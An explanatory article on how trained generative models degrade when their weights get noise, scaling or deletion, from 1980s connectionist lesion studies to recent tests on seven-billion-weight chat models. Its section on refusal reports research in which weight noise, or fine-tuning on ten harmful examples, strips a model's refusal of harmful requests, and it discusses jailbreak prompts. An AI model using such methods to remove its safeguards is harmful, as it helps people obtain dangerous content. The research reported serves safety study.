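# How trained generative models respond when their weights are gradually corrupted by noise or shrunk toward zero

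## What does it mean to damage a trained model gradually?

A generative model is a program that produces new text or images after training on many examples. Its behaviour depends almost entirely on its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that then stay fixed. A language model of modest size has about seven billion of them. Anyone with a copy of the model can alter its weights, for example by adding a small random number to each, multiplying them all by 0.9, or setting some of them to zero. The altered model still runs because the order of its calculations hasn't changed, so you can only tell from its output whether the change did harm.

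To damage a model gradually is to add noise to its weights or shrink them toward zero, repeat this at increasing strengths, from a change too small to notice to one that leaves the model producing only gibberish, and score the model at each strength. Researchers do this partly because weights in ordinary use already carry small errors, which engineers introduce by rounding them to save memory. The amount of damage an ability survives is also evidence about how the network stores it, since an ability spread over many weights should outlast one that depends on a few. Researchers are also interested in how performance declines, because some machines get worse little by little as conditions worsen, while others work normally up to a limit and then fail. Whether a trained model appears to decline gradually or fail suddenly can depend on the kind of damage, the unit used to measure it and the test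 used to score the model.

### From weights to text

Most current language models are neural networks called transformers. A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Each token has its own vector, a list of a few thousand numbers, and the vectors pass through a stack of layers. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) damaged LLaVA 1.6, an image-and-text model, to compare its naming errors with those of stroke patients. LLaVA 1.6 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens and 40 layers.

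A layer has two parts. Attention mixes into each token's vector some information from the tokens before it, by way of four matrices with the names query, key, value and output. A feed-forward block then transforms each vector on its own, with two or three more matrices. Nearly all the weights sit in these matrices, and the basic operation is the same throughout. Each output number is a weighted sum of input numbers:

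y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Between these steps sit normalisation layers, which rescale each vector to a standard size.

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the final token's vector into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + …)

Suppose the text so far is "The cat sat on the" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "mat", "floor" and "moon", with logits 2, 1 and 0, which give probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The program either takes the most probable token or samples one according to these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the whole calculation for the next token. If damage to the model leads to a wrong token, that token therefore becomes part of the input for everything that follows.

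Image generators differ from language models mainly in their output. Most are diffusion models, which start from random static and remove a little of it at each of many steps, so there is no next token to score. Their weights are also stored in large matrices, so an experimenter can damage them in the same ways.

### Loss, perplexity and task scores

Loss measures how much probability a model gives to real text. The tester runs the model on a passage that a person wrote and records the probability p of the actual next token at each position. The loss is the average of −ln p over the passage. A token with probability 1 contributes 0 to the sum, one with probability 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with probability 0.01 contributes 4.6. Perplexity is exp(loss). A perplexity of 21 means that the model's uncertainty is, on average, the same as in a choice among 21 equally likely tokens. Lower is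 better for both measures. A model that spread its probability evenly over 32,000 tokens would have a perplexity of 32,000 and a loss of 10.4.

A task score is the share of test items that a model gets right, with each item counted as a pass or a fail. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses MMLU (multiple-choice questions on general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics problems) and HumanEval (short programming exercises), among other tests. Guessing scores about 0.25 on MMLU, which offers four options per question, whereas random characters almost never pass a programming exercise, so "near zero" has to mean near the score that guessing would get on the same test.

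The same damage can affect loss and task scores differently. If the three logits above shift from 2, 1 and 0 to 1.7, 1.4 and 0.2, the probability of "mat" falls from 0.67 to 0.51, and its contribution to the loss rises from 0.41 to 0.67. But "mat" is still the most probable token, so a score based only on the top token doesn't change. The test item fails only when the margin, the gap between the two highest logits, has shrunk to zero.

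### Kinds of damage

Additive noise changes each weight w to w + ε, where ε is a random number drawn separately for each weight. With uniform noise, ε is equally likely to fall anywhere between −a and a. With Gaussian noise, ε follows a bell curve centered on zero with standard deviation σ. About two-thirds of the changes are smaller than σ, but there is no upper limit on their size. In a model with seven billion weights, about 14 would change by more than 6σ.

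A change of 0.005 is trivial for a weight of 0.5 but overwhelming for a weight of 0.001. Noise proportional to each weight removes that disparity. Yang and colleagues used the form w(1 + ε), with ε Gaussian, so large weights receive large errors and a weight of zero stays at zero. They preferred this to deleting weights or silencing units because they could increase the noise in fine steps and apply it one layer at a time, and because it makes the signal noisier while preserving the statistical structure of the network's activations. The standard deviation of ε ran from 1.1 to 2.0, and even at 1.1 nearly one in five altered weights changes sign. But a noise level is hard to interpret without knowing what share of the model received it. Each run altered only one of 40 layers, and as few as a tenth of the units in it, and the mildest settings lowered picture-naming accuracy by only 5 to 10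 percentage points.

Weight scaling multiplies every weight by the same factor c, between 1 and 0. It involves no randomness and preserves the ratios between the weights.

Deletion sets some weights to zero. The experimenter may delete random weights, the smallest weights, or whole layers. *Weight-Adjusted Gradients Reveal Parameter Importance and Failure Modes in LLMs* (2026) cites an earlier finding that, as layers were removed, performance held steady until the cuts reached the early-to-middle layers, then collapsed abruptly and did not recover with further training.

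### Putting doses on one scale

The first common unit for noise is the standard deviation. Uniform noise on [−a, a] has a mean squared value of a²/3, so its standard deviation is a/√3, or about 0.58a. Uniform noise of ±0.01 therefore corresponds to Gaussian noise with σ = 0.0058. The two have nearly the same effect because each output number includes a sum of thousands of separate errors, ε₁x₁ + … + εₙxₙ, and the distribution of such a sum is close to a bell curve for either kind of noise. If X is the length of the input vector, √(x₁² + … + xₙ²), the summed error has a standard deviation of σX.

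The damage can also be measured as a distance. If the d weights of a model are the coordinates of a single point, noise moves that point by the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the weights. Each squared change averages σ², so the distance is about σ√d, and with billions of weights it hardly varies from one random draw to the next. For Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba model with about seven billion weights, Chen and colleagues report a distance of 250.99 at σ = 0.003, which matches the formula's 0.003 × √7,000,000,000 = 251.0.

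Noise and the changes made by training can be compared by their length. The distance from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen2.5-7B-1M, an official further-trained version, is 152. The distance to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a sibling model for mathematics, is 1,821. Both models work, yet random noise just over a quarter as long as the second distance reduces Qwen2.5-7B's coding score to zero. Length alone therefore cannot predict harm, because the direction of the change also matters.

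Relative noise strength is σ divided by r, the root-mean-square weight, which is the square root of the average squared weight. Unlike σ and length, it takes account of how large the weights were to begin with. In *Unveiling the Mystery of Weight in Large Foundation Models*, Si, Jiang and Shen (2025) examined nine large models for language, images or both and found that their weights were nearly Gaussian, with a mean within 0.00001 of zero. With a mean that small, r is practically equal to the standard deviation of the weights.

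Dividing by r compares the error in a weighted sum with the size of the sum itself. Noise adds an error of about σX to each output. If the weights scatter around zero with no particular relation to the input, the output without noise is about rX, so the ratio of error to signal is σ/r. Because training fits weights to their inputs, this ratio is only a rough guide to harm.

The ratio can vary widely between matrices in one model. In an invented but plausible example, matrix A has weights with r = 0.05, matrix B has weights with r = 0.005, and both receive Gaussian noise with σ = 0.005. Each output sums 4,096 inputs of size about 1, so X is about 64.

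- In A, a typical output is 0.05 × 64 = 3.2 and the error on it is 0.005 × 64 = 0.32. The relative noise strength is 0.1, and the output is still recognisably the old one.
- In B, the error is again 0.32, but a typical output is also only 0.32. The relative noise strength is 1, and half of the variance in what comes out is noise.

An average over the whole model would hide this. If A and B had the same number of weights, their pooled root-mean-square would be 0.036 and the pooled relative noise strength would be 0.14, which looks harmless.

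The spread of the weights does vary within trained models, though perhaps seldom by a factor of ten. *Weight Initialization and Variance Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) recommends starting a transformer's matrices at a standard deviation of about 0.02. As the paper's small GPT-2-style model trained, the spread of its attention weights grew fast in the lower layers and more slowly higher up. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares types of matrix in finished models. In Qwen2, the key matrix's standard deviation is far from those of the other matrices, while in LLaMA 3, a model family from Meta, the standard deviations are closer together. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025) finds that the spread also changes from layer to layer. Both of these papers normalise the values before comparing them, so their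 results show that the differences exist but not how large they are in absolute terms.

Some experimenters deal with the problem by fixing the ratio and letting σ vary. *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, a paper of 2020, set the noise in each layer as a multiple of the standard deviation with which that layer had started. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, drew a random direction v and stretched its part in each layer i to the length of that layer's weights θᵢ:

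v̂ᵢ = (vᵢ / ‖vᵢ‖) · ‖θᵢ‖

They then added α times this vector to the weights. The noise in a layer has length α‖θᵢ‖, and dividing the lengths of the noise and the weights by the square root of the number of weights in the layer shows that α is the relative noise strength in every layer. They report that language models are completely broken beyond α = 0.5. Chen and colleagues instead gave every weight the same σ, and their test model's coding score is gone at σ = 0.006. The two numbers are in different units, and converting between them requires r for each layer.

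The other kinds of damage fit on the same scale:

| Damage | A weight w becomes | Typical change relative to r |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise on [−a, a] | w + u | a / (√3 · r) |
| Gaussian noise | w + ε | σ / r |
| Noise proportional to the weight | w(1 + ε) | σ |
| Scaling by a factor c | cw | 1 − c |
| Deleting a random share p | 0 or w | √p |

Deleting 4 per cent of the weights at random is therefore as large a change as adding noise at a relative strength of 0.2. The size of the change also depends on which weights are deleted. If the weights follow a Gaussian distribution centred on zero, the half with the smallest magnitudes contributes only about 7 per cent of the sum of squares, so deleting that half is a change of 0.27, compared with 0.71 for a random half. Changes of equal size don't necessarily do equal harm. Scaling all the weights by 0.8 is also a change of 0.2, but it preserves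 their signs and relative sizes.

### The shape of the decline

The curve of a model's score against the amount of damage starts at the undamaged score and ends at the score expected from guessing. In graceful degradation, performance falls gradually as damage increases, whereas in collapse it drops from near normal to near zero over a small increase in damage.

Chen and colleagues' coding results for Qwen2.5-7B show the parts of such a curve. They raised σ in steps of 0.0005 along one random direction. The undamaged model scored 0.88, and the score stayed between 0.86 and 0.89 up to σ = 0.002. The small ups and downs in this flat stretch are probably chance. The curve then bent downward in a shoulder between 0.0025 and 0.004, with scores of 0.83, 0.80, 0.74 and 0.74. The next four steps were the cliff, with scores of 0.54, 0.45, 0.11 and 0, and the score stayed at zero from 0.006 onward.

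How abruptly a score must fall to count as a collapse is a matter of judgement. One simple gauge is the damage that removes 90 per cent of the score divided by the damage that removes 10 per cent. A score that fell in a straight line to zero would give 9. By interpolation between the measured points, the coding score has fallen by 10 per cent at σ of about 0.0031 and by 90 per cent at about 0.0056, a ratio of 1.8. That is a collapse by any sensible standard, though a visibly slower decline comes before it. The spacing of the tests also matters. Tests only at σ = 0, 0.003 and 0.006 would have given scores of 0.88, 0.80 and 0, which would not show whether the score fell suddenly or steadily between the last two.

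Many of these curves are shaped like a flattened S. *NoisyCoconut* (2026) reports this shape for every model it tested, although it added noise to the hidden states, the vectors that pass between layers, and not to the weights. As the noise grew, accuracy held fairly steady, then fell steeply, then levelled off near random guessing. With noise a fifth as long as the hidden state, accuracy was still within 2 to 5 per cent of normal. An S-curve counts as graceful degradation when the fall stretches over a wide range of damage and as collapse when the fall is narrow.

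Loss, unlike a score, rises as a model gets worse. Chen and colleagues also trained a small GPT-2-style model with 127 million weights on web text, then added Gaussian noise in steps of 0.005 up to 0.035. The loss rose from 3.05 without noise to 3.07, 3.13, 3.29, 3.68, 4.62, 6.08 and finally 7.41. It generally rose faster as the noise grew, but no single step took the model from good to useless, so this is graceful degradation by the definition above. Perplexity rose from 21 to about 1,650 over the same range, which means the model was useless for writing by the end.

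A single model can also lose one behavior abruptly and another gradually. When Peng and colleagues damaged four open models, refusal of harmful requests held steady and then dropped abruptly, while they describe general capability as declining gradually from the first perturbation.

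## Why were neural networks expected to fade smoothly?

The idea that a damaged network should decline gradually comes from connectionists, the psychologists and computer scientists who in the 1980s began to model the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. In *The Appeal of Parallel Distributed Processing*, McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton asked why people are smarter than machines, even though machines are quicker and more precise. Part of the connectionist answer was that brains store knowledge differently from computers.

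A conventional program stores each fact at its own address, whereas a connectionist network spreads each memory across many connections, which also store other memories. This happens because training on one example changes many weights, and later examples change the same weights again. Hinton (1986) defended such distributed representations as a way to implement older theories of knowledge in parallel networks, and argued that they bring unexpected benefits, such as automatic generalisation.

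Neural networks were expected to degrade gracefully because they spread each memory over many connections. If a memory rests on a thousand connections and ten of them fail, 99 per cent of its support remains, so recall should get slightly worse for every memory and no memory should vanish. Plaut and Shallice (1993), in *Deep Dyslexia*, gave this as a reason to model brain damage with networks, because partial damage produces states between perfect performance and total impairment that can be compared with patients' behaviour. Bechtel (2002), in *Connectionism and the mind*, lists graceful degradation among the attractions of connectionism.

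### Two memories in sixteen weights

Kutztown University's student exercise *PDP Pattern Associator Model to Illustrate Learning and Graceful Degradation* applies the argument to a very small network. (PDP stands for parallel distributed processing, the connectionists' name for their approach.) Four input units encode a sight and four output units encode a smell, and each unit is either plus or minus. The sight of a rose is + − − + and its smell is − − + +. The sight of a steak is + − + − and its smell is − + + −. Every input connects to every output, which makes 16 weights. An output unit is plus if the weighted sum of its inputs is above zero.

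Students train one set of weights on the rose and another on the steak, then add the two sets together, and the combined network can produce both smells. The weights can also be worked out by hand. For each memory, multiply the output by the input and divide by 4, then add the results for the two memories:

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
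| Output 2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Output 3 | 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Output 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |

For the rose, output 1 receives 0.5 × (−1) + (−0.5) × 1 = −1, as it should. Every other sum also comes to exactly +1 or −1, for both memories. The memories don't interfere because multiplying their input patterns position by position and adding the products gives zero.

All eight non-zero weights are used for both the rose and the steak. Cutting one of them halves the sum at its output unit for both memories, but the sum keeps its sign, so the answer is still right. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to all 16 weights gives each sum four random errors, which together have a standard deviation of 2σ. An output is wrong only if that combined error exceeds 1 in the wrong direction. The chance that all four outputs are right is 91 per cent at σ = 0.25, 50 per cent at 0.5, 23 per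 cent at 1 and 13 per cent at 2, compared with 6 per cent for guessing. It takes about 12 times as much noise to remove 90 per cent of this score as to remove 10 per cent. For Qwen2.5-7B's coding score, the ratio was 1.8.

The little network does degrade gracefully, but partly for reasons specific to it. It has only one layer, so errors don't pass through further layers, and its wrong answers don't become part of its next input. Distributed storage also doesn't make memories fail at different levels of damage. The rose and the steak use the same weights and have the same margin for error, so they are lost together. In a larger network with the same property, many memories could fail at about the same level of damage.

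A damaged distributed network loses a little of everything, whereas a program with one corrupted routine loses that function completely but may run normally until it needs it. Kutztown University overstates this contrast when it claims that computers fail completely after the slightest damage to their hardware.

### A damaged reading network

Connectionists tested the idea by deliberately damaging networks. Plaut and Shallice describe an early case from 1986, in which Hinton and Sejnowski trained a network with 20 intermediate units to turn 20 three-letter words into their meanings, each represented as a pattern of 30 features. When they removed one intermediate unit at a time, only 1.4 per cent of the responses were wrong. But 59 per cent of the wrong responses were the exact meaning of a different word, so damage that hardly changed the network's average performance could still change a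 single answer completely.

Hinton and Shallice took this further in 1991 by trying to reproduce deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, in which a person may read RIVER as "ocean" and also confuses words that look alike. According to Plaut and Shallice, the network had 28 input units for letters, 40 intermediate units and 68 output units for features of meaning such as "has legs" or "made of metal". Another 60 "clean-up" units received signals from the meaning units and sent signals back to them. About 3,300 connections joined the units, and the network learned 40 short words in five categories, such as animals and foods.

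Signals ran in a loop between the meaning units and the clean-up units, so the network revised its answer over seven steps. A first rough pattern of meaning moved toward the nearest learned meaning, which connectionists call an attractor. CAT and COT look alike, so they produce similar rough patterns, but these patterns move toward different attractors.

Hinton and Shallice removed random units, removed random connections or added random noise to the weights, at a range of strengths, and ran all 40 words through ten versions of each lesion. They counted a response only if the resulting pattern was close to one word's meaning and clearly closer to it than to any other. Otherwise they recorded an omission. The errors fell into four types:

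- visual, such as reading CAT as "cot"
- semantic, such as reading CAT as "dog"
- both at once, such as reading CAT as "rat"
- unrelated, such as reading CAT as "mug"

All but one type of lesion produced the first three kinds of error more often than chance. Damage near the letter units caused more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units caused more semantic ones. Hinton and Shallice explained this mixture by proposing that damage shifts the borders between attractors, so a rough pattern that used to end up at "cat" now ends up at "cot". *Attractor dynamics in word recognition* supports this account, reporting the same combination of errors in an intact network given degraded input.

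Attractors complicate the connectionist argument. They absorb small errors entirely, because a slightly wrong pattern still moves to the right meaning. Once an error is large enough, the network produces a complete but wrong word. A single word can go from right to wrong in one step, so a smooth decline appears only in an average over many words and random lesions.

Damaged networks often kept much of their knowledge of words that were scored as omissions. After Hinton and Shallice removed every connection from the meaning units to the clean-up units, the network still read 40 per cent of the words. In 92 per cent of the omissions, its output pattern was closer to the correct category than to any other, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

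The location of the damage mattered as well as its size. Removing 30 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units left 35 per cent of words correct, which was slightly worse than removing the whole pathway to the clean-up units. Schapiro, McClelland and colleagues found a similar effect in a two-sided distributed network in *Why Bilateral Damage Is Worse than Unilateral Damage to the Brain*. Damage to both sides was catastrophic, while equally extensive damage to one side often had little effect. Spreading knowledge over many connections protects a network less when the damage reaches every part that could have compensated.

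In the reading study, cutting the connections from the clean-up units back to the meaning units left 75 per cent of the food words correct, but at best 34 per cent in any other category. The network seemed to have a special store for foods, but the same lesion did not have that effect when Hinton and Shallice trained the network again from different random starting weights. Which abilities survive damage to a small network can depend on those starting weights, so a result from a single trained network needs repeating with others.

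### Thaler's dying networks

In *Death of a Gedanken Creature*, Thaler (1995) asked what a network does when its connections are gradually destroyed while its input stays the same. His imaginary animal has two sensory cells, one hidden unit and one output unit. The two sensory cells give matching signals (0 and 0, or 1 and 1) for food and different signals for a predator. An output of 0 means approach and 1 means flee.

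Each sensory cell connects to the hidden unit and to the output unit with weights of +1, and the hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2. The hidden unit fires if its input exceeds 1.5, and the output unit fires if its input exceeds 0.5. When the animal meets food that sets both sensory cells to 1, the hidden unit receives 2 and fires, the output unit receives 2 − 2 = 0, and the animal approaches. If the −2 connection is lost, the output unit receives 2 and fires, and the animal flees. If the remaining connections are lost too, the output unit receives nothing and stops firing, so the animal approaches again, but now without any information from its senses. Thaler calls such responses hallucinations.

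Thaler then trained a larger version with five hidden units and 15 weights. He fixed both inputs at ½, which stands for neither food nor predator, and recorded the output as he cut more and more connections at random. He repeated this for 10,000 simulated deaths. The outputs clustered at 0 and 1, the two answers the network had learned. Smaller clusters appeared at 0.27, 0.50 and 0.73, which he traced to advanced damage.

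Thaler measured nothing else in this experiment, and the result is modest evidence that dying networks replay their memories. The usual kind of output unit gives a value near 0 or 1 whenever its total input is far from the threshold, whatever the reason, and this network had only one output. Thaler also mentions a network trained on pictures that produced complex images when disrupted. A result like that would be more informative, because random values are very unlikely to form a recognisable picture.

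The rest of the paper, published in the *Journal of Near-Death Studies*, is about people. Thaler suggests that near-death experiences are familiar impressions that noise calls up in a failing brain. He also suggests that logical thought fails abruptly, like a string of Christmas lights with one dead bulb, while the brain's parallel networks fade through a series of scenes. The simulation doesn't test these ideas, but it does show that a damaged network with a constant input can jump back and forth between learned answers instead of moving steadily from right to wrong.

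### Cutting connections versus adding noise

Connectionists at first assumed that the kind of damage didn't matter much. Plaut and Shallice had found the same pattern of errors after removing connections, removing units and adding noise to weights. In 2007, Lambon Ralph, Lowe and Rogers argued that semantic dementia and a form of encephalitis differ because they damage the same network in different ways. Cutting connections in their model harmed knowledge of all objects equally, as semantic dementia does. Adding noise harmed knowledge of animals more than knowledge of artefacts such as tools, as the encephalitis does.

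In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Guest, Caso and Cooper (2020) repeated the experiment with two training sets. Both contained 48 objects, each described by 216 features marked present or absent. One set came with a published software version of the model, and the researchers generated the other from probabilities in an early description of the model. They trained 20 networks on each set, damaged each network ten times at every strength, and tested it on naming objects from their visual features.

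| Training set | After cutting connections | After adding noise |
|---|---|---|
| Software set | animals and artefacts equally impaired | animals more impaired |
| Generated set | artefacts more impaired | animals more impaired |

With the generated set, cutting and noise therefore spared opposite categories in the same networks. The effects were small, and the disadvantage for animals after noise was only about a quarter as large as with the software set. But the reversal held on average across 20 versions of the generated set. In a supplement, Guest and colleagues also trained 300 simpler networks, which had no loops and hence no attractors, on each set. In these networks, cutting and noise spared opposite categories with both sets.

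Guest and colleagues traced the difference mainly to the number of features per object, which is about 36 for animals in the generated set and 26 for artefacts. A simplified calculation suggests why this would matter. If a unit needs a total input of 1 and receives it equally from k active inputs, each weight is 1/k. Adding independent noise with standard deviation σ to each weight gives the total an error with standard deviation σ√k, which grows with k. Cutting a random share q of the weights reduces the total by q on average, regardless of k, but the standard deviation of that loss is √(q(1 − q)/k), which shrinks as k grows. Noise therefore disrupts objects with many features more, while uneven cuts disrupt them less. The real networks are more complicated, and the animals were also easier to confuse because they were similar to one another.

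The two kinds of damage differ more clearly when they are extreme. When Guest and colleagues cut every connection in another small network, only the fixed bias inputs to each unit remained, and the network gave the same answer, a living thing, for every object. Under extreme noise, the answers varied from one network to another.

The kind of damage doesn't always change the result. Guest and colleagues also damaged 12 copies of a network that Botvinick and Plaut had designed to carry out the steps of making tea or coffee. Noise on the weights, noise on the units' activity, cut connections and removed units all had much the same effect. With mild damage, the network tended to skip a whole stage when making coffee, such as adding cream, and to insert a stage that didn't belong when making tea. It had learned only those two long routines, so each error was a slip from one into the other.

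Weight scaling was the exception to smooth decline. The drinks network made no errors with coffee until its weights were multiplied by less than 0.88, and none with tea until the factor fell below 0.49. Below those thresholds, it omitted stages. With its weights halved, it could still make tea without errors but could no longer make coffee. The object-naming networks also declined over a narrow range, with accuracy at its ceiling when the factor was above 0.75 and at its floor below 0.55.

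## What happens to a language model as random noise in its weights grows?

The connectionists damaged networks that had learned a few dozen words or objects. Two research groups have since added increasing amounts of Gaussian noise to chat models with seven or eight billion weights, and both found that the models kept working despite a surprising amount of it. They disagree about whether general ability then declines gradually or abruptly. Peng and colleagues concluded that a model's refusal of harmful requests vanishes abruptly while its general ability fades gradually. In *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, an early version of *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) concluded that general knowledge, mathematics and coding also hold steady and then collapse.

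### Refusing harmful requests

Peng and colleagues tested Vicuna 1.5, Mistral 0.2 and the chat versions of LLaMA2 and LLaMA3. They scaled their random directions to each layer's weights, so the size of the multiplier α is the noise strength relative to the weights. They varied α from −0.5 to 0.5 in 20 steps, where a negative α subtracts the noise instead of adding it.

At each step the damaged model answered 80 prompts from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests such as one for a tutorial on creating and distributing viruses. The attack success rate was the percentage of requests that the model didn't refuse. Without noise, the rate on the full set of 520 requests was 0.19 per cent for LLaMA2 and 2.5 per cent for Vicuna, the highest of the four models.

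The attack success rate hardly changed as the noise grew, then rose abruptly, which Peng and colleagues compare to a step function. They call the flat region around the original weights the "safety basin". They found it in all four models, and also when they moved the weights along two random directions at once. This surprised them because training can undo refusal so easily. Further training on ten harmful examples raised LLaMA2's attack success rate on the 80 requests from about zero to 90 per cent, which had suggested that any change to the weights would do damage.

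The relative noise strengths tested were about 0.05 apart, so the experiment can't distinguish a drop that happens over a range of 0.05 from one that happens over 0.005.

Peng and colleagues detected refusals by searching each reply for typical refusal phrases, so a reply of pure gibberish counts as a successful attack. If noise only made the models produce gibberish, the attack success rate would still jump, so a jump alone isn't evidence that noise affects refusal in particular. The search can also count a reply as a refusal when it isn't one, as happened when the original LLaMA2, before its chat training, sometimes repeated its instructions.

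Peng and colleagues checked for this by measuring LLaMA2's perplexity on 80 ordinary prompts. Perplexity stayed low until the relative noise strength passed 0.4, but the model stopped refusing before that. They also replaced the phrase search with Llama Guard 2, a model trained to classify replies as safe or unsafe, and again found a basin. At α = −0.25, LLaMA2 correctly calculated that a company spending $8,000 in one year and half as much in the next spends $12,000 in total, and when asked for the virus tutorial, it began a list of guidelines. So within a band of noise, the model still writes and calculates but no longer refuses. Beyond 0.4, where attack success rates are highest, the replies counted as successes are a mix of compliance and gibberish.

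At α = +0.25, the results were reversed. LLaMA2 refused the virus request but said the spending question didn't contain enough information. The noise in the two cases differed only in sign, and a noise pattern and its negative are equally likely to be drawn. These single replies are weak evidence, but they suggest that the edge of the safety basin is closer in some random directions than in others.

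To compare models, Peng and colleagues defined a score called VISAGE. It is the average percentage of attack requests that fail, taken over noise strengths from −0.5 to 0.5 and leaving out any setting at which every attack succeeds. They averaged it over three random directions, after a trial with eight gave nearly the same figure. LLaMA3 scored 90.4 when given LLaMA2's instructions, LLaMA2 scored 85.3 and Mistral 82.0. Vicuna's score is 77.4 in one published table and 73.3 in another. Because of that exclusion, the score mainly reflects how reliably a model refuses while it is still inside the basin. Peng and colleagues call it an average depth and leave the basin's width for later work.

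The basin also depends on the text that comes before the request. Chat models usually receive a system prompt, which contains standing instructions that the user doesn't see. Removing it lowered the score of an older Mistral model, version 0.1, from 74.1 to 20.8. When Vicuna had no system prompt, adding a little noise to its weights sometimes made it safer, because it refused more often.

Noise had a similar effect on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Peng and colleagues tried six that an existing collection listed as effective against LLaMA2. Four worked, but some slightly perturbed copies of the model resisted them much better. Six prompts are a very small sample, though the result was the same for Vicuna with its own set. A jailbreak fitted to one exact set of weights seems to depend on those weights more than refusal does. Peng and colleagues mention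 adding noise to the weights before each reply as a simple defence, but they point out that an attacker could design prompts to work on many noisy copies at once.

### The evidence that general ability fades

Peng and colleagues tested the gradual decline of general ability much less thoroughly than the sudden change in refusal. Their evidence for the decline comes from one model, LLaMA2-7B-chat, perturbed along one random direction and tested on three MMLU subjects: abstract algebra, American history and American foreign policy.

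Two of the three subjects don't decline from the start. The abstract algebra score has another peak at α = 0.2, and the foreign policy score is slightly higher at 0.15 than with no noise. Chance could explain both. The abstract algebra test has only 100 questions, so luck can easily move a score by four or five percentage points. A test this small can't rule out a real improvement or establish the shape of a gentle decline. However, none of the three curves shows a sudden change like the one in refusal.

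Chen and colleagues disagree with the conclusion and attribute the difference to scoring. They say that Peng and colleagues scored the probabilities the model gave to answers, while in their own tests the model wrote an answer, which they marked right or wrong.

### Task scores under equal noise

Chen and colleagues used the chat versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Mistral model, because the versions without chat training couldn't hold the conversations the tests require. They added Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation to every weight, regardless of the size of the surrounding weights. At each noise level, they ran MMLU, GSM8K for mathematics, HumanEval for coding and AdvBench for safety.

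Their graphs plot how far each score falls below the best score on its curve, divided by the curve's range, so that 0 is the best score and 1 is the worst. The resulting curve has a flat floor with steep walls on either side, which is why it is called a basin. This scaling lets different tests share one graph, but it also makes every curve rise to 1, whether the model's lowest score is zero or the 0.25 that guessing earns on MMLU.

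The untransformed scores for Qwen2.5-7B are therefore more informative. Its safety score stayed at exactly 1 up to σ = 0.001. Its MMLU score stayed at 0.76, and its mathematics score at 0.84, up to 0.0015. The coding scores, which decline through a shoulder and then a cliff, can be turned back into counts, because HumanEval has 164 exercises:

| Noise σ | Coding score | Exercises solved (approx.) |
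|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.88 | 144 |
| 0.0025 | 0.83 | 136 |
| 0.004 | 0.74 | 121 |
| 0.005 | 0.45 | 74 |
| 0.006 | 0 | 0 |

Chance would typically shift the undamaged score by about four exercises, so the loss of eight at a noise level of 0.0025 may reflect real damage, and the loss of 23 at 0.004 is unlikely to be chance. At 0.004 the model fails about one in six of the exercises it used to solve, and by 0.006 it fails all of them.

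The shoulder weakens Chen and colleagues' claim that scores inside the basin are "literally unchanged". The claim holds for safety, mathematics and MMLU, but only up to a noise strength of 0.001 or 0.0015, which is at most a quarter of the strength that destroys coding ability. For coding, it doesn't quite hold at any strength. Chen and colleagues write that the coding score stays between 0.88 and 0.89 up to 0.0015, but their table gives 0.86 at that strength. The difference is only about three exercises and could easily be measurement noise, but the coding score fluctuates and then gradually declines, so the basin has no clear edge for coding.

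The model's replies also change inside the basin. Chen and colleagues observed that a damaged model often words its answer differently while reaching the same correct result. A flat score therefore means the noise hasn't yet changed which answers are right, but the wording may change long before the model makes more mistakes.

### Two definitions of a basin

Chen and colleagues define a basin in two ways. Their strict definition requires the transformed score to be exactly 0, so the damaged model must match the best score anywhere on its curve. This is awkward because Qwen2.5-7B solved slightly more coding exercises at σ = 0.0005 than without noise (0.89 against 0.88), which puts the undamaged model outside its own coding basin.

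The soft definition allows for a small loss. A model has a σ-basin on a test if

S(θ) − E[S(θ + ε)] ≤ τ

where S is the score, θ the original weights, ε Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, E the average over many draws of the noise, and τ the largest loss that the tester is willing to accept. The size of the basin then depends on τ. Chen and colleagues put the safety basin of Qwen2.5-7B at σ = 0.003, on the grounds that its average safety score there is still at least 0.9. They use the same 0.003 as the model's basin size when they compare it with the distances that further training moves the weights. But coding has already fallen from 0.88 to 0.80 at that strength, and a tester who accepted a loss of only 0.05 would put the edge of the coding basin at about 0.0025.

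The soft definition is more useful because it describes the coding curve better and doesn't suggest a natural boundary. Any smooth curve has a region where the loss stays below a chosen τ, so finding a soft basin doesn't by itself show that the model will collapse outside it. The evidence for collapse is the steepness of the curve between 0.004 and 0.006.

### Whether random directions behave alike

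Chen and colleagues say that different random directions gave nearly identical results, which makes it less likely that a curve drawn along one direction is a fluke. They support this with a statistical test based on repeated sampling.

For the strict definition, the test draws a random direction, adds noise along it, scores the model and records a success if the score matches the best one. After n draws there are x successes. The share x/n is an estimate of how many directions form a basin, but it could be too high by luck, so the test looks for a cautious lower limit. It uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, which is the success probability p_lower at which x or more successes would turn up by luck only rarely:

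P(X ≥ x, if the true probability is p_lower) = γ/2

Here X is the number of successes and γ is the accepted risk of error. Chen and colleagues set γ at 0.01 and n at 100,000. If 90,500 draws succeeded, for example, the lower limit would be about 0.903, which is close to the observed share of 0.905 because the sample is large.

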